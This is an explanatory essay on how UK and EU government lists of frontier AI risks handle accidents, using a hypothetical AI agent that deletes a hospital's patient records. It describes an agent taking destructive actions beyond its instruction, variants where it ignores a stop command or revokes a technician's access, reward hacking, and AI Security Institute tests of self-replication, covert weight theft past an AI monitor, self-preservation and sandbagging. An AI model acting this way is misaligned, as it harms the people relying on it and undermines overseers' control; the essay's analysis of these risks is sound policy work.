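# How government lists of frontier AI risks handle accidents

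## What counts as an AI accident, and which documents list frontier risks

Since 2023, governments have published lists of the dangers of frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. That paper set the scope of a meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries agreed a joint declaration. Later summits produced further texts, and in 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice with a list of risks for the largest AI developers to assess. Most of the headings in these documents concern either people who use AI to do harm or AI systems that escape human control, but some harm fits neither category.

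In a hypothetical case, a hospital's storage server is almost full, and a technician tells an AI agent to free up space. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task.) The agent has permission to delete files. It sorts the folders by size and finds that the largest holds patient records that nobody has opened for months. It deletes the folder and the backup copies on the same server, confirms that there is enough space, and reports the task as complete.

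Nobody in this story misused anything. The technician wanted disk space, and the company that built the agent wanted it to be helpful. The agent did not take anything over either. It acquired no money or new accounts, made no copies of itself, and stopped when the job was done. The technician could have halted it at any moment but did not know there was a reason to.

### Basic terms

An accident is harm that an AI system's own behaviour causes and that no user or developer intended, where the system is not seeking power or trying to escape control. An accident can still be someone's fault. If an agent deletes a hospital's patient records and nobody intended it to, the deletion is an accident even if the hospital was negligent in giving the agent delete rights.

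Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. If a disgruntled employee had told the agent to wipe the hospital's records, the same loss would have been misuse.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. This is close to the wording of the EU code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's unofficial web page *Safety & Security Chapter*. Others use the phrase more widely. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, also applies it to people gradually handing important decisions to AI systems and then finding it hard to take them back. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complains that policymakers have to act on loss of control without a shared understanding of what it means. Takeover is the extreme form, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people.

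Misalignment means that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. It is a very broad cause of harm. According to the UK discussion paper, even discrimination by a biased model can count as an alignment problem. The storage agent was misaligned in this sense, and so is a system that resists shutdown. The EU code lists misalignment as one of the things from which loss of control may emerge, but that does not bring the hospital case under the loss-of-control heading. The heading is about people losing the ability to direct a model, and a misaligned model can do a great deal of damage while they still have that ability.

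Two variations on the case are harder to classify. In the first, the technician types "delete everything older than five years", forgetting that this includes patient records, and the agent does so. The harm is still unintended, so it is not misuse in the sense above. But it is a stretch to attribute it to the agent's own behaviour, since a simple script would have done the same. The sensible test is how much of the destructive choice the agent made itself. The case is mainly human error carried out through a tool if the instruction spelled out the deletion, but an accident if the instruction left a gap and the agent chose to delete the patient records. Many real instructions will fall somewhere between the two.

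Now suppose the technician notices the deletion halfway through and sends a stop command, but the agent carries on to the last folder before it halts. One ignored command is evidence that people cannot "reliably" control the system, as the definition of loss of control puts it, but it hardly proves that they have lost the ability to shut it down. It is better to treat the lost records as an accident and the ignored command as a warning. That reading would change if the agent regularly ignored such commands or took steps to keep them from working, such as revoking the technician's access.

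### Accidents in the older classifications

Ten years ago, the hospital case would clearly have fit within AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is entirely about accidents. It describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". It also notes that public discussion often called work on reducing accident risk "AI safety".

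They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no more messes (reward hacking).
- The designer has a good way to judge the robot's behaviour, but it costs too much to use often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight).
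- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

The hospital case is a negative side effect. Amodei and colleagues explained the mechanism with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so breaking the vase is the better option if it makes the robot even slightly faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can hardly add one for every object the robot might damage. The designer meant "move the box, subject to common sense about everything else", but the objective includes only the first part. In the hospital case, disk space corresponds to the box and patient records to the vase.

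The parallel is imperfect because the robot maximises a formal reward, whereas a present-day agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and has learned from a great deal of text about how people behave. We can hope it has learned something about the value of patient records. But its developers taught it this indirectly, by training on examples and human preferences, and the UK government paper says that a system can only approximately learn desirable behaviour this way.

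There is no easy technical fix either. Amodei and colleagues considered, among other ideas, penalising change itself. The crudest version penalises the agent more as the distance d(s_i, s_0) grows between the present state of the environment, s_i, and an earlier state, s_0. Such an agent would also resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. A better version compares the state that follows from the agent's actions with the state that would have followed under a passive policy, π_null. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop. The penalty also depends on how distance is measured. If the measure counts only gigabytes, deleting old log files is as large a change as deleting patient records of the same size.

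In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues also expected accidents to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because a system that only makes recommendations has limited scope for harm, while one that acts directly can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct. They did not separate loss of control from accidents. They considered a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective an extreme example of an accident, and they preferred to discuss ordinary ones. Loss of control later got its own heading in lists of frontier risks.

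The division of AI risk into accidents and misuse soon became common, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it "a prevailing approach in the field". They defined accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and their typical example was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. They defined misuse more broadly than the definition above, as unethical use of AI, of which malicious use is only the clearest case.

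They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures that surround a technology. For instance, AI that helped one state track another's nuclear missiles might push both towards striking first in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned and no one had misused anything.

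What looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars. Investigators at the hospital would want to ask similar questions, starting with who gave the agent permission to delete and how rushed they were. The 2019 scheme therefore keeps accidents as a category but adds to the causes to investigate.

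The policy analysts Arnold and Toner (2021) also used the category in *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They warned policymakers that such failures would do more harm as machine learning entered critical systems such as hospitals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) continued the criticism of the older scheme. It compared three of the 2016 definitions with real cases, paying particular attention to aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

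### The documents

The government lists differ in how much official authority they carry. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), published a week before the Bletchley summit, has a notice that it "does not represent government policy". Its annex, the Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), has a similar notice on its cover. According to Public Sector Executive, a trade publication, the annex covers uncertainties in AI development, risks from future systems and scenarios up to 2030. In the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), ministers encouraged developers to publish their safety policies.

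The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a statement of intent backed by 28 countries and the EU, not a treaty. A journalist at Fortune (2023) considered it mostly "a pretty good snapshot" of how those governments understood AI at the time. The summit texts from Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) are not treaties either.

Only the EU has put its list inside a legal framework, which has its own terms. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work, like the hospital. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One hospital's lost records would be unlikely to qualify,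 but the same fault in a model that thousands of hospitals use might.

A specified systemic risk is one of the four risks that every signatory of the code's safety chapter must assess. A risk source is a property of a model or its setting, such as misalignment, that can lead to harm. A serious incident is an event that has led to harms listed in the Act and that the company must report.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it offers providers that prove compliance in other ways.

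| Document | Date | Author | Legal force | Main headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the AI Safety Summit | 2023, before the summit | UK government | None; sets the summit's scope | Misuse; loss of control |
| Frontier AI: capabilities and risks | 25 October 2023 | UK government | None; discussion paper | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control |
| Future Risks of Frontier AI (Annex A) | October 2023 | Government Office for Science | None; not government policy | Uncertainties in development; risks from future systems; scenarios to 2030 |
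| Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety | October 2023 | UK government | None; encourages voluntary publication of safety policies | Misuse; loss of control; societal harms |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; text from the UK government | Political declaration, not binding | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | Systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
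| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed; text from the Future of Life Institute | Voluntary; one way to comply with the AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

The headings on a risk list matter because they affect where work and money go. The UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the focus of its summit and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other bodies. Under the EU code, a signatory always has to assess the four specified risks and, as CSET notes in its summary, is also expected to identify others that its model may pose. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, runs tests and decides how much risk it will accept. If the model exceeds that level, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back,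 and it reports on all this to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. It must also give its testers enough staff, computing power and engineering support, so the list affects its budget too. A company can still test whether its agents delete things they should keep, but these requirements apply only after someone has made the case that such deletion is a systemic risk. Nobody has to make that case for cyber offence, because it is one of the four specified risks.

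## The UK papers of 2023

In the weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published five documents on frontier AI: an introduction to the summit, a discussion paper with two annexes, and a guide to the safety policies of AI companies. All five mention accidents, but none has a heading for accidents as a whole. The first annex comes closest, with a list of eight future risks that includes three kinds of accident. Elsewhere, accidents mostly appear as causes of other risks or as examples in arguments about other topics.

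### The scope of the summit

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested a broad one, under which safety means preventing AI from doing harm and limiting the harm it does. The harm could be accidental as well as deliberate, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. The definition covers a hospital losing its patient records because of an AI agent that manages its storage.

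The government then narrowed its focus to the harms it thought most likely at the frontier, which were misuse and loss of control. Its examples of misuse were a bad actor using AI in a biological or cyber attack, to develop dangerous technologies or to interfere with critical systems. It described loss of control in one line, without an example, as the risks that come with advanced systems whose behaviour people would want to match their own "values and intentions". The line doesn't explain what has to go wrong with these systems. A generous reading would include the storage agent, since everyone involved wanted it to respect the hospital's intentions, but then "loss of control" would mean no more than "misalignment".

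The government's definition of safety includes accidental harm, but accidents were neither on the summit's agenda nor among the risks that the government left to other international and domestic processes.

A reasonable defence of this is that the summit lasted two days, had room for about 100 people, and would have achieved little by covering every harm in the definition. The government gave its excluded risks only as examples, so others could also be excluded. Data protection regulators also already know that lost patient records are a problem. Still, one of the government's reasons for holding the summit was that a system's design, training data and uses can interact in ways that are "near impossible to predict". Such interactions are a typical cause of accidents, whereas someone planning a biological attack would want the system to behave predictably.

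### Causes and examples in the discussion paper

The discussion paper is far broader. Before its three headings (societal harms, misuse and loss of control), it has a section on "cross cutting risk factors", which are technical and social conditions that could make several risks worse. Many of them would count as risk sources in the EU's later vocabulary. This section contains most of the paper's material on the causes of accidents.

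The explanation starts with the enormous range of behaviour possible for a system that can write any text or code. Developers could restrict this range, but a restricted system may not be competitive. Systems often behave in ways nobody anticipated, and they frequently fail in situations that differ enough from their training data. Developers cannot fully specify what they want, so a system may end up with goals they did not intend. Evaluators cannot test every situation, and the government expected new kinds of failure to appear after release. Developers may not notice these failures, because it is hard to track how people use a released model.

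This is a good explanation of how the storage agent could come to delete the records. But a factor that makes other risks worse gets attention only through those risks, which in this paper are mostly misuse and loss of control. The paragraph on robustness, which means that a system keeps working properly under unfamiliar conditions, has one sentence about systems that fail in situations unlike their training. Most of the paragraph is about safeguards that fail when users attack them, which is a misuse problem. The paper returns to unintended goals at length under loss of control, as a reason why a future system might try to reduce human influence. Neither discussion deals with failures that harm somebody directly, without an attacker or an attempt to gain influence.

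Some failures of that kind appear under societal harms. False information is the clearest case, and the only one where the government used intent to separate accidents from misuse. It is a societal harm if a model invents facts and a user passes them on in good faith, but misuse if a person deliberately uses a model to spread falsehoods. The government also mentioned unintended effects such as models radicalising people, nudging users towards harmful actions or suggesting toxic substances as medicine.

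A chatbot that tells a patient to take something poisonous counts as a societal harm, but a medical algorithm that misdiagnoses patients or recommends the wrong prescription comes under loss of control. Both errors are unintended, and they may make the patient equally ill.

The placement makes sense only as a step in an argument about people gradually handing over decisions to AI. The medical algorithms are evidence that organisations already use misaligned systems that cause harm in unexpected ways. Organisations keep using them, often because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. Many users also overestimate how reliable AI is. As more of the economy depends on such systems, taking back control becomes more expensive, and society may end up moving in a direction that nobody chose and that is hard to reverse.

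That argument may well be right, but the misdiagnosed patient is only a minor part of it. The remedy for gradual handover is to keep the ability to withdraw a system. Misdiagnosis calls for a better algorithm and a doctor who checks its answers, and a hospital would want both even if it could switch the algorithm off at any time.

The government also described a more dramatic form of loss of control, in which an AI system actively reduces human control. This requires a system that is disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite countermeasures, and the storage agent meets neither condition.

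The paper's lack of attention to accidents by agents is easier to understand given how limited agents were at the time. The government observed that they often got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves and failed at crucial steps. Agents that could not finish a task had less opportunity to cause damage by completing it. The government also noted that frontier systems were competent in general but lacked detailed knowledge of particular companies and projects, which it classed as a limit on their usefulness. The same ignorance is dangerous in a more capable agent with permission to delete files, because the agent can delete them without knowing what they are for.

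The government may still have considered accidents important. It warned readers that the paper covered only some salient examples. It also reported a suggestion that AI developers learn from healthcare, aviation and nuclear engineering, which have spent decades trying to prevent accidents.

### Three kinds of accident in Annex A

The most explicit treatment is in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science wrote after consulting more than 50 experts. Paragraph 85 divides likely future risks into eight categories:

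- AI gives a malicious actor new capabilities.
- Someone without malicious intent misapplies a model.
- A model performs poorly at its intended purpose, for example by making biased decisions.
- Several AI systems interact and produce unintended outcomes.
- AI interacts with wider social, political and economic systems.
- People lose control and oversight, and an autonomous model then takes harmful actions.
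- People rely too much on AI systems and cannot later undo this.
- Public concern about AI prevents people from realising its benefits.

Misapplication, poor performance and bad interactions between systems can all be accidents. The hospital case fits best under poor performance. The fit is a little awkward because an agent that quickly frees up disk space and checks the result performs badly only by a measure that nobody wrote down.

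Small changes to the story would move it to another category. If the hospital had put a general office assistant in charge of clinical storage against the developer's advice, the accident would be misapplication. If a second agent, responsible for keeping an off-site backup identical to the server, had found the folder missing and deleted its own copy, each agent would have done its job, and the loss of the last copy would be an unintended outcome of their interaction.

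The loss-of-control category fits the hospital case poorly. It describes people losing control and the model then doing harm, but the hospital's technician had control the whole time. Nobody was watching the agent, but if every unsupervised action counted as a loss of control, the category would include the ordinary work people buy agents to do.

This short list is the closest the UK papers come to an official category for accidents. Each entry is about a line long, with no ranking or estimate of likelihood. The next topic after the list is existential risk.

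The first of the paper's five scenarios for 2030, "Unpredictable advanced AI", describes accidents in more detail. The scenarios are meant to help officials and companies test their plans, and the Government Office for Science stressed that they are not predictions. In this one, open-source developers of the late 2020s combine existing systems into highly capable agents. Given a task, an agent devises its own sub-goals and learns whatever skills or software it needs. It puts its main objective ahead of avoiding collateral damage, and may hijack data and computing resources to reach it. Most users try to avoid these side effects, but some have accidents, and others use the agents to cause harm on purpose.

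The collateral damage in this scenario is much like the broken vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The hijacked computing resources are harder to classify. An agent that takes over someone else's servers has gained resources that nobody gave it, which looks like seeking power, but in the scenario it does so to complete its task. If it occupies an idle server for an hour and leaves when the job is done, it has more in common with the storage agent than with a system that seeks lasting influence. The case for calling it loss of control is much stronger if the agent keeps the server for later or stops the owner from reclaiming it. During the first hour, the owner may be unable to tell which is happening.

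The scenario's summary mentions both "malicious attacks and accidental damage", but only attacks have their own policy question at the end, which is whether the authorities can keep up with widespread AI attacks. Accidents could come under the questions of how to hold open-source developers to account, especially across borders, or how to ensure safety before pursuing the benefits.

In the fifth scenario, "AI disappoints", AI has improved only a little by 2030, and inaccurate systems cause harm through unsound decisions. In the first scenario, by contrast, agents do damage because they are good at pursuing an objective. Accidents are therefore possible with both unreliable and highly capable AI, and improving the models will not necessarily eliminate them.

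The Government Office for Science also did not assume that accidents would be small. According to paragraph 88 of its paper, an AI model could threaten human existence only if it had some control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or finance, and could manipulate them while making countermeasures ineffective. The danger could then come from a misaligned model pursuing a goal such as gathering power, or from "unintended side effects". The paper reports that many experts consider existential risk very unlikely. Since side effects and power-seeking could both lead to the same catastrophe in this account, the size of the harm cannot distinguish accidents from loss of control.

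The paper then describes possible pathways to catastrophe, two of which could consist largely of accidents. In one, competition leaves a single company's model underlying many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In the other, people become irreversibly dependent on systems they do not fully understand and cannot contain the failures. Misalignment, the remaining pathway, is the only one for which the office specified that the system would have to be able to avoid correction or being switched off.

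Some of the suggested safeguards would also help against ordinary accidents. Developers could consider carefully which tools a model may use, and they could install tripwires, which detect misalignment or unintended behaviour and shut the system down. At the hospital, a tripwire might halt any agent that tries to delete a large number of patient files, though it would have been simpler not to give the agent permission to delete them. According to the paper, experts are divided over whether such measures are technically feasible. Much of the doubt about shutdown systems is about whether a future model would try to avoid being switched off, which matters much less for an agent that would not resist shutdown.

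### Mishaps in a paper about threats

*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the discussion paper's other annex, is a UK government security assessment that draws partly on intelligence. It defines a risk as a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts, and a threat as a "malicious risk involving an actor with intent", so an accident can be a risk but not a threat.

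The government did not consistently treat threats as requiring malice and intent. Under the heading "Threat actors", it wrote that generative AI allows potentially anyone to pose a threat through "malicious use, misuse or mishap", although a mishap involves neither. The slip is minor, but it shows how awkwardly accidents fit into a vocabulary designed for attackers. The paper's next paragraphs discuss criminals and terrorists and do not mention mishaps again.

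In the part on physical risks, the government also warned that AI could bring new risks of failure as organisations build it into infrastructure, and that some risks would almost certainly be unforeseen, including those that result from the unpredictability of AI systems. The annex names six risks as the most significant up to 2025, and one of them, "Insecure use and misuse", relates closely to accidents. It covers data leaks, biased systems and bad human decisions based on information that an AI system made up. It also includes inappropriate use by a large organisation, which could have unintended consequences and lead to cascading failures, where one breakdown causes the next.

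"Misuse" in this entry must include organisations that use AI unwisely but without meaning harm. This is wider than the usual definition, which is a practical disadvantage because a reader who sees "misuse" in a security assessment will think of attackers and how to stop them. Most of those methods would not help an organisation whose AI system fails while its staff are using it in good faith.

The table shows where several kinds of accident belong in the four risk papers. "Definition only" means the harm falls under the summit introduction's definition of safety but outside the summit's stated scope.

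| Kind of accident | Summit introduction | Discussion paper | Annex A | Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent does damage as a side effect of its task | Definition only | Cross-cutting risk factors | Scenario 1; the nearest category is poor performance | General remark on unpredictability |
| A system fails in an unfamiliar situation | Definition only | Cross-cutting risk factors | Poor performance in intended use | Risks of failure in physical systems |
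| A chatbot gives dangerous false advice | Misinformation, left to other processes | Societal harms | Poor performance in intended use | Insecure use and misuse |
| A medical algorithm misdiagnoses a patient | Definition only | Loss of control | Poor performance in intended use | Insecure use and misuse |
| A model makes biased decisions | Bias, left to other processes | Societal harms | Poor performance in intended use | Insecure use and misuse |
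| An honest user relies on a system for an unsuitable job | Definition only | Loss of control, as overreliance | Misapplication by a non-malicious actor | Insecure use and misuse |
| Several AI systems interact badly | Definition only | No specific place | Unintended outcomes from interactions | No specific place |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement, because the papers rarely give an example for each category. The side effect in the top row, which is what happened at the hospital, is the only kind of accident that does not clearly fit a category in any of the four papers.

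### What the government asked of companies

The UK government's guide for developers, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, deals with accidents better than the government's risk lists do. It describes nine processes that companies might adopt. The government called the document a potential menu and did not require or recommend any particular combination. The guide is organised more by what companies can do than by types of harm, so several of the processes apply whether or not anyone intended the harm.

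The guide defines "dangerous capabilities" as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident". The government suggested that developers test for these capabilities and, separately, for "controllability issues", meaning a model's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. The storage agent fits this second definition almost perfectly.

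The examples are much narrower than the definitions. For dangerous capabilities, the government named cyber attack skills, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. For controllability, it mentioned a model that can copy itself and run on other computers. A developer could test for every example without finding out whether its agent deletes things it should keep.

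If the developer of the storage agent had followed the guide conscientiously, it would have tried to assess all plausible and consequential risks before release, including unlikely ones that could do severe harm. It would have set risk thresholds, levels of risk that trigger action, and decided in advance which safeguards to add at each. It would also have been ready to pause if the model reached a threshold without those safeguards in place. The government used cyber attacks and fraud as examples of thresholds, but a company could also set one for destructive errors by agents.

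The developer would also have released the agent on a small scale, or in a way it could reverse, before releasing it widely. It would have required the hospital to run tests suited to its own setting, and given the hospital the information to do so. These tests may be the most useful step for an accident of this kind, because the developer cannot know which folders matter to a particular hospital. The hospital can set up a copy of its server and see what the agent deletes.

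After the accident, the developer would have reported it to the relevant government authority. The guide covers any incident in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, substantial harm, whether or not the company has released the system. The report could include who was affected, which model was involved and how people could have avoided the harm. Nobody has to show that there was an attacker or that the system resisted control. If the hospital's permissions had blocked the deletion at the last moment, the incident would still have counted as a near miss, and the developer and the authorities would have learned a lot about the agent from it.

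Outsiders would also have had a way to report the problem. The government suggested that companies accept reports of many kinds of vulnerability, meaning safety and security problems in a model after release. These include misalignment, poor performance and jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards. The example of poor performance is a healthcare chatbot that gives wrong information and harms patients. The discussion paper, published two days earlier, used a similar medical error as an example of loss of control.

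Unlike misuse, however, accidents do not get their own process. For misuse, the government proposed that companies monitor how people misuse their models, filter harmful requests and responses, restrict suspicious users, and prepare to withdraw a model quickly. Most of this would not have helped the hospital. A filter would let through a harmless request to free up disk space, and the technician had done nothing suspicious. Quick withdrawal would have helped other hospitals that used the same agent. The guide presents it as a response to worst-case or consistent misuse, but a company could also use it after an accident.

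### Autonomy risks and the AI Security Institute

In February 2024 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation on how to regulate AI. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, named three areas of concern: "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks". Autonomy risks took the place of loss of control.

The new name could have covered more accidents. The glossary describes an autonomous system as one that can act without the "express intent or oversight of a human". The storage agent fits this description because the technician asked for disk space and never expressed an intention to delete patient records. But according to the law firm Steptoe's *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI*, the government used the heading primarily for advanced AI that avoids human control.

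Accidents do not fit well under the other two headings either. As Steptoe summarised them, societal harms included effects on workers, intellectual property, bias, privacy, trustworthy content and competition, while misuse included electoral interference, cyber attacks, other crime and AI-based weapons. Societal harms also included best practice in the public sector, so that heading might cover an AI agent losing records at a publicly run hospital, but it would not cover the same loss at a private one.

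The response does contain a short passage on agents that is relevant to accidents. The UK government expected that future agents might pursue complex goals with little supervision. It asked how people would trace an agent's actions to someone responsible, how agents would ask for approval before acting, and how people could interrupt them. A request for approval would have saved the patient records if the technician had read it before answering. The government also made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, but said that it would legislate only when confident that this was right.

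The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in November 2023, has since divided the subject differently again. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse.

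The autonomous systems domain covers misuse that escalates out of control and systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". The second category is broad enough to include many accidents caused by AI agents, and some of the institute's methods come from industries that study accidents. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster, such as a hospital losing all its patient records, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

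In practice, the institute's questions in this domain are mainly about systems that evade control. It asks whether models can subvert the measures meant to restrain them, and whether they tend towards severely misaligned actions, such as causing catastrophic harm directly or trying to escape human control permanently. It has built a 50-task benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one evaluation, a model has to steal model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) while completing a legitimate task, without another AI model detecting the theft. Future tests would look for self-preservation and for models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. The storage agent could do well on all of these tests, since it concealed nothing and reported the deletion as a success.

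The AI Security Institute places other accidents under societal resilience, which it describes as a new activity for 2025. There it lists dangers to health or security from unreliable AI outputs, instability from interacting agents, overreliance, and risks to national infrastructure that has AI built into its core systems. These resemble several of the categories in Annex A.

The division affects how the institute studies these risks. It tests autonomous systems before and after release, sometimes with simulated websites and networks. For societal resilience, it plans to collect data on how people and organisations use AI, conduct interviews and case studies, and work with experts on remedies. That is a sensible way to learn what goes wrong in hospitals and businesses, but much of the evidence will arrive only after the fact. To catch a destructive agent before release, testers would have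 to give it an ordinary task in a realistic setting and check whether it damaged anything else. The agenda does not describe such a test, although the institute points out that it cannot publish all its methods. Its 2026 agent tests are discussed later, alongside that year's incidents.

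## The Bletchley Declaration and later summit texts

The Bletchley Declaration has one sentence on where the main dangers of frontier AI might come from. In the text that the UK government published, these are "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The two halves roughly match the categories in the government's introduction to the summit, misuse and loss of control. EU legislators later reused the phrase in the AI Act, so it matters what the second half means. There are at least three ways to read it:

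- On the loss-of-control reading, it covers loss of control and nothing else. Poor alignment comes in only as a cause.
- On the misalignment reading, it covers any misaligned behaviour, even if people could have stopped the system at any time.
- On the any-harm reading, it covers every harm that nobody meant to cause, including harm from honest human mistakes.

The hospital's lost patient records fall outside the phrase on the loss-of-control reading and inside it on the other two.

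### Testing the three readings

The wording alone supports conflicting readings. An "issue" of control sounds milder than a loss of control. A driver who skids on ice for two seconds has had an issue of control, and perhaps a technician whose agent deletes the wrong folder has too. That favours the misalignment reading. But drafters who wanted to cover all misaligned behaviour would not have needed the words "of control".

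The contrast between "intentional" and "unintended" supports the any-harm reading because it seems meant to divide all risks in two, but some cases fit neither category well. If a hospital manager uses a general chatbot in good faith to set drug doses, that is not intentional misuse. It is also odd to call it a control problem relating to alignment, since the chatbot may be behaving exactly as its developers intended. The any-harm reading covers this case only if we ignore most of the phrase.

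The signatories said the issues arise partly because frontier capabilities are poorly understood and hard to predict. This fits the misalignment reading, since unpredictable systems cause accidents even when people can switch them off, but unpredictability is also a standard reason to worry about loss of control. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the obvious danger is an attacker.

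Three sentences after the disputed phrase, the Bletchley Declaration warns of serious and even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". This seems to support the any-harm reading, because it sorts harm only by intent. But a government that reads the earlier phrase narrowly can still accept the warning, since a system that escapes human control also does unintentional harm, at least from the point of view of the people who built it.

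The warning is also limited to harm from "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models, and deleting a folder is not one of them. The hospital's records were lost because the agent had permission to delete them and did not recognize what they were for. One could argue that the significant capability is carrying out a task without supervision, and that this is what made the agent dangerous. That argument is fair, but applying the text to the hospital case in this way takes some interpretation.

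The best evidence against the any-harm reading is in the paragraph on developers. The signatories encouraged companies to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, in particular to "prevent misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks". If issues of control included all unintended harm, the first two items would cover almost every risk, leaving hardly any others to amplify. The third item could simply be redundant, but it makes good sense if the first two leave something out. The declaration also gives an example of an amplified risk, disinformation, which existed long before frontier AI.

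The declaration also has a separate paragraph on risks in daily life. This paragraph comes after a list of fields where AI is already used, including health, and it names safety, human oversight, privacy and data protection among its concerns. The declaration therefore covers the hospital case, whatever the disputed phrase means.

Everyday accidents can fall under the Declaration's frontier paragraph as well as its daily-life paragraph. The two paragraphs differ in the kind of AI they cover, and an agent built on a frontier model could come under both. The countries welcomed the work of existing international bodies on daily-life risks and affirmed that these issues were urgent, but for frontier risks they set themselves an agenda and asked developers for plans.

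The host government's own summary favours the loss-of-control reading. The UK press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) shortens the phrase to "unintended issues of control of frontier AI", which omits alignment and mentions only control over the system. We would expect this wording if the UK had meant loss of control all along, but the other countries signed the longer version.

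The any-harm reading is the hardest to defend. Of the other two, the loss-of-control reading is probably what the hosts meant, but the misalignment reading better fits the mild word "issues" and the remark about unpredictability. A government that wanted to discuss accidents at a later summit could quote the phrase in support without distorting it, though another government could reply that the phrase was never about accidents.

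The table applies the readings to the hospital case and some variations on it.

| Case | Loss of control | Misalignment | Any unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes patient records to free up space | No | Yes | Yes |
| The technician's instruction covers the records by mistake, and the agent obeys | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| The agent ignores a stop command and deletes the last folder before halting | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
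| The agent revokes the technician's access so that nobody can stop it, and deletes the records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disgruntled employee tells the agent to delete the records | No | No | No; this is misuse |

Better science might have led to a better-drafted declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the text on the day it came out but noted that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". He also thought it exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of systems that can take a broad range of actions in open-ended environments. An AI agent on a hospital server fits that description, whether or not it would ever resist control.

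### How the roundtables divided the risks

On the first day of the summit, participants met in eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The other four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) records the main points from each roundtable. The government published it as chair of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy.

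Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the table on loss of control. According to the summary, current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. Future models would probably improve in all these respects. Participants did not consider current models an existential risk. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. The summary mentions restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, and even a pause, as possible responses.

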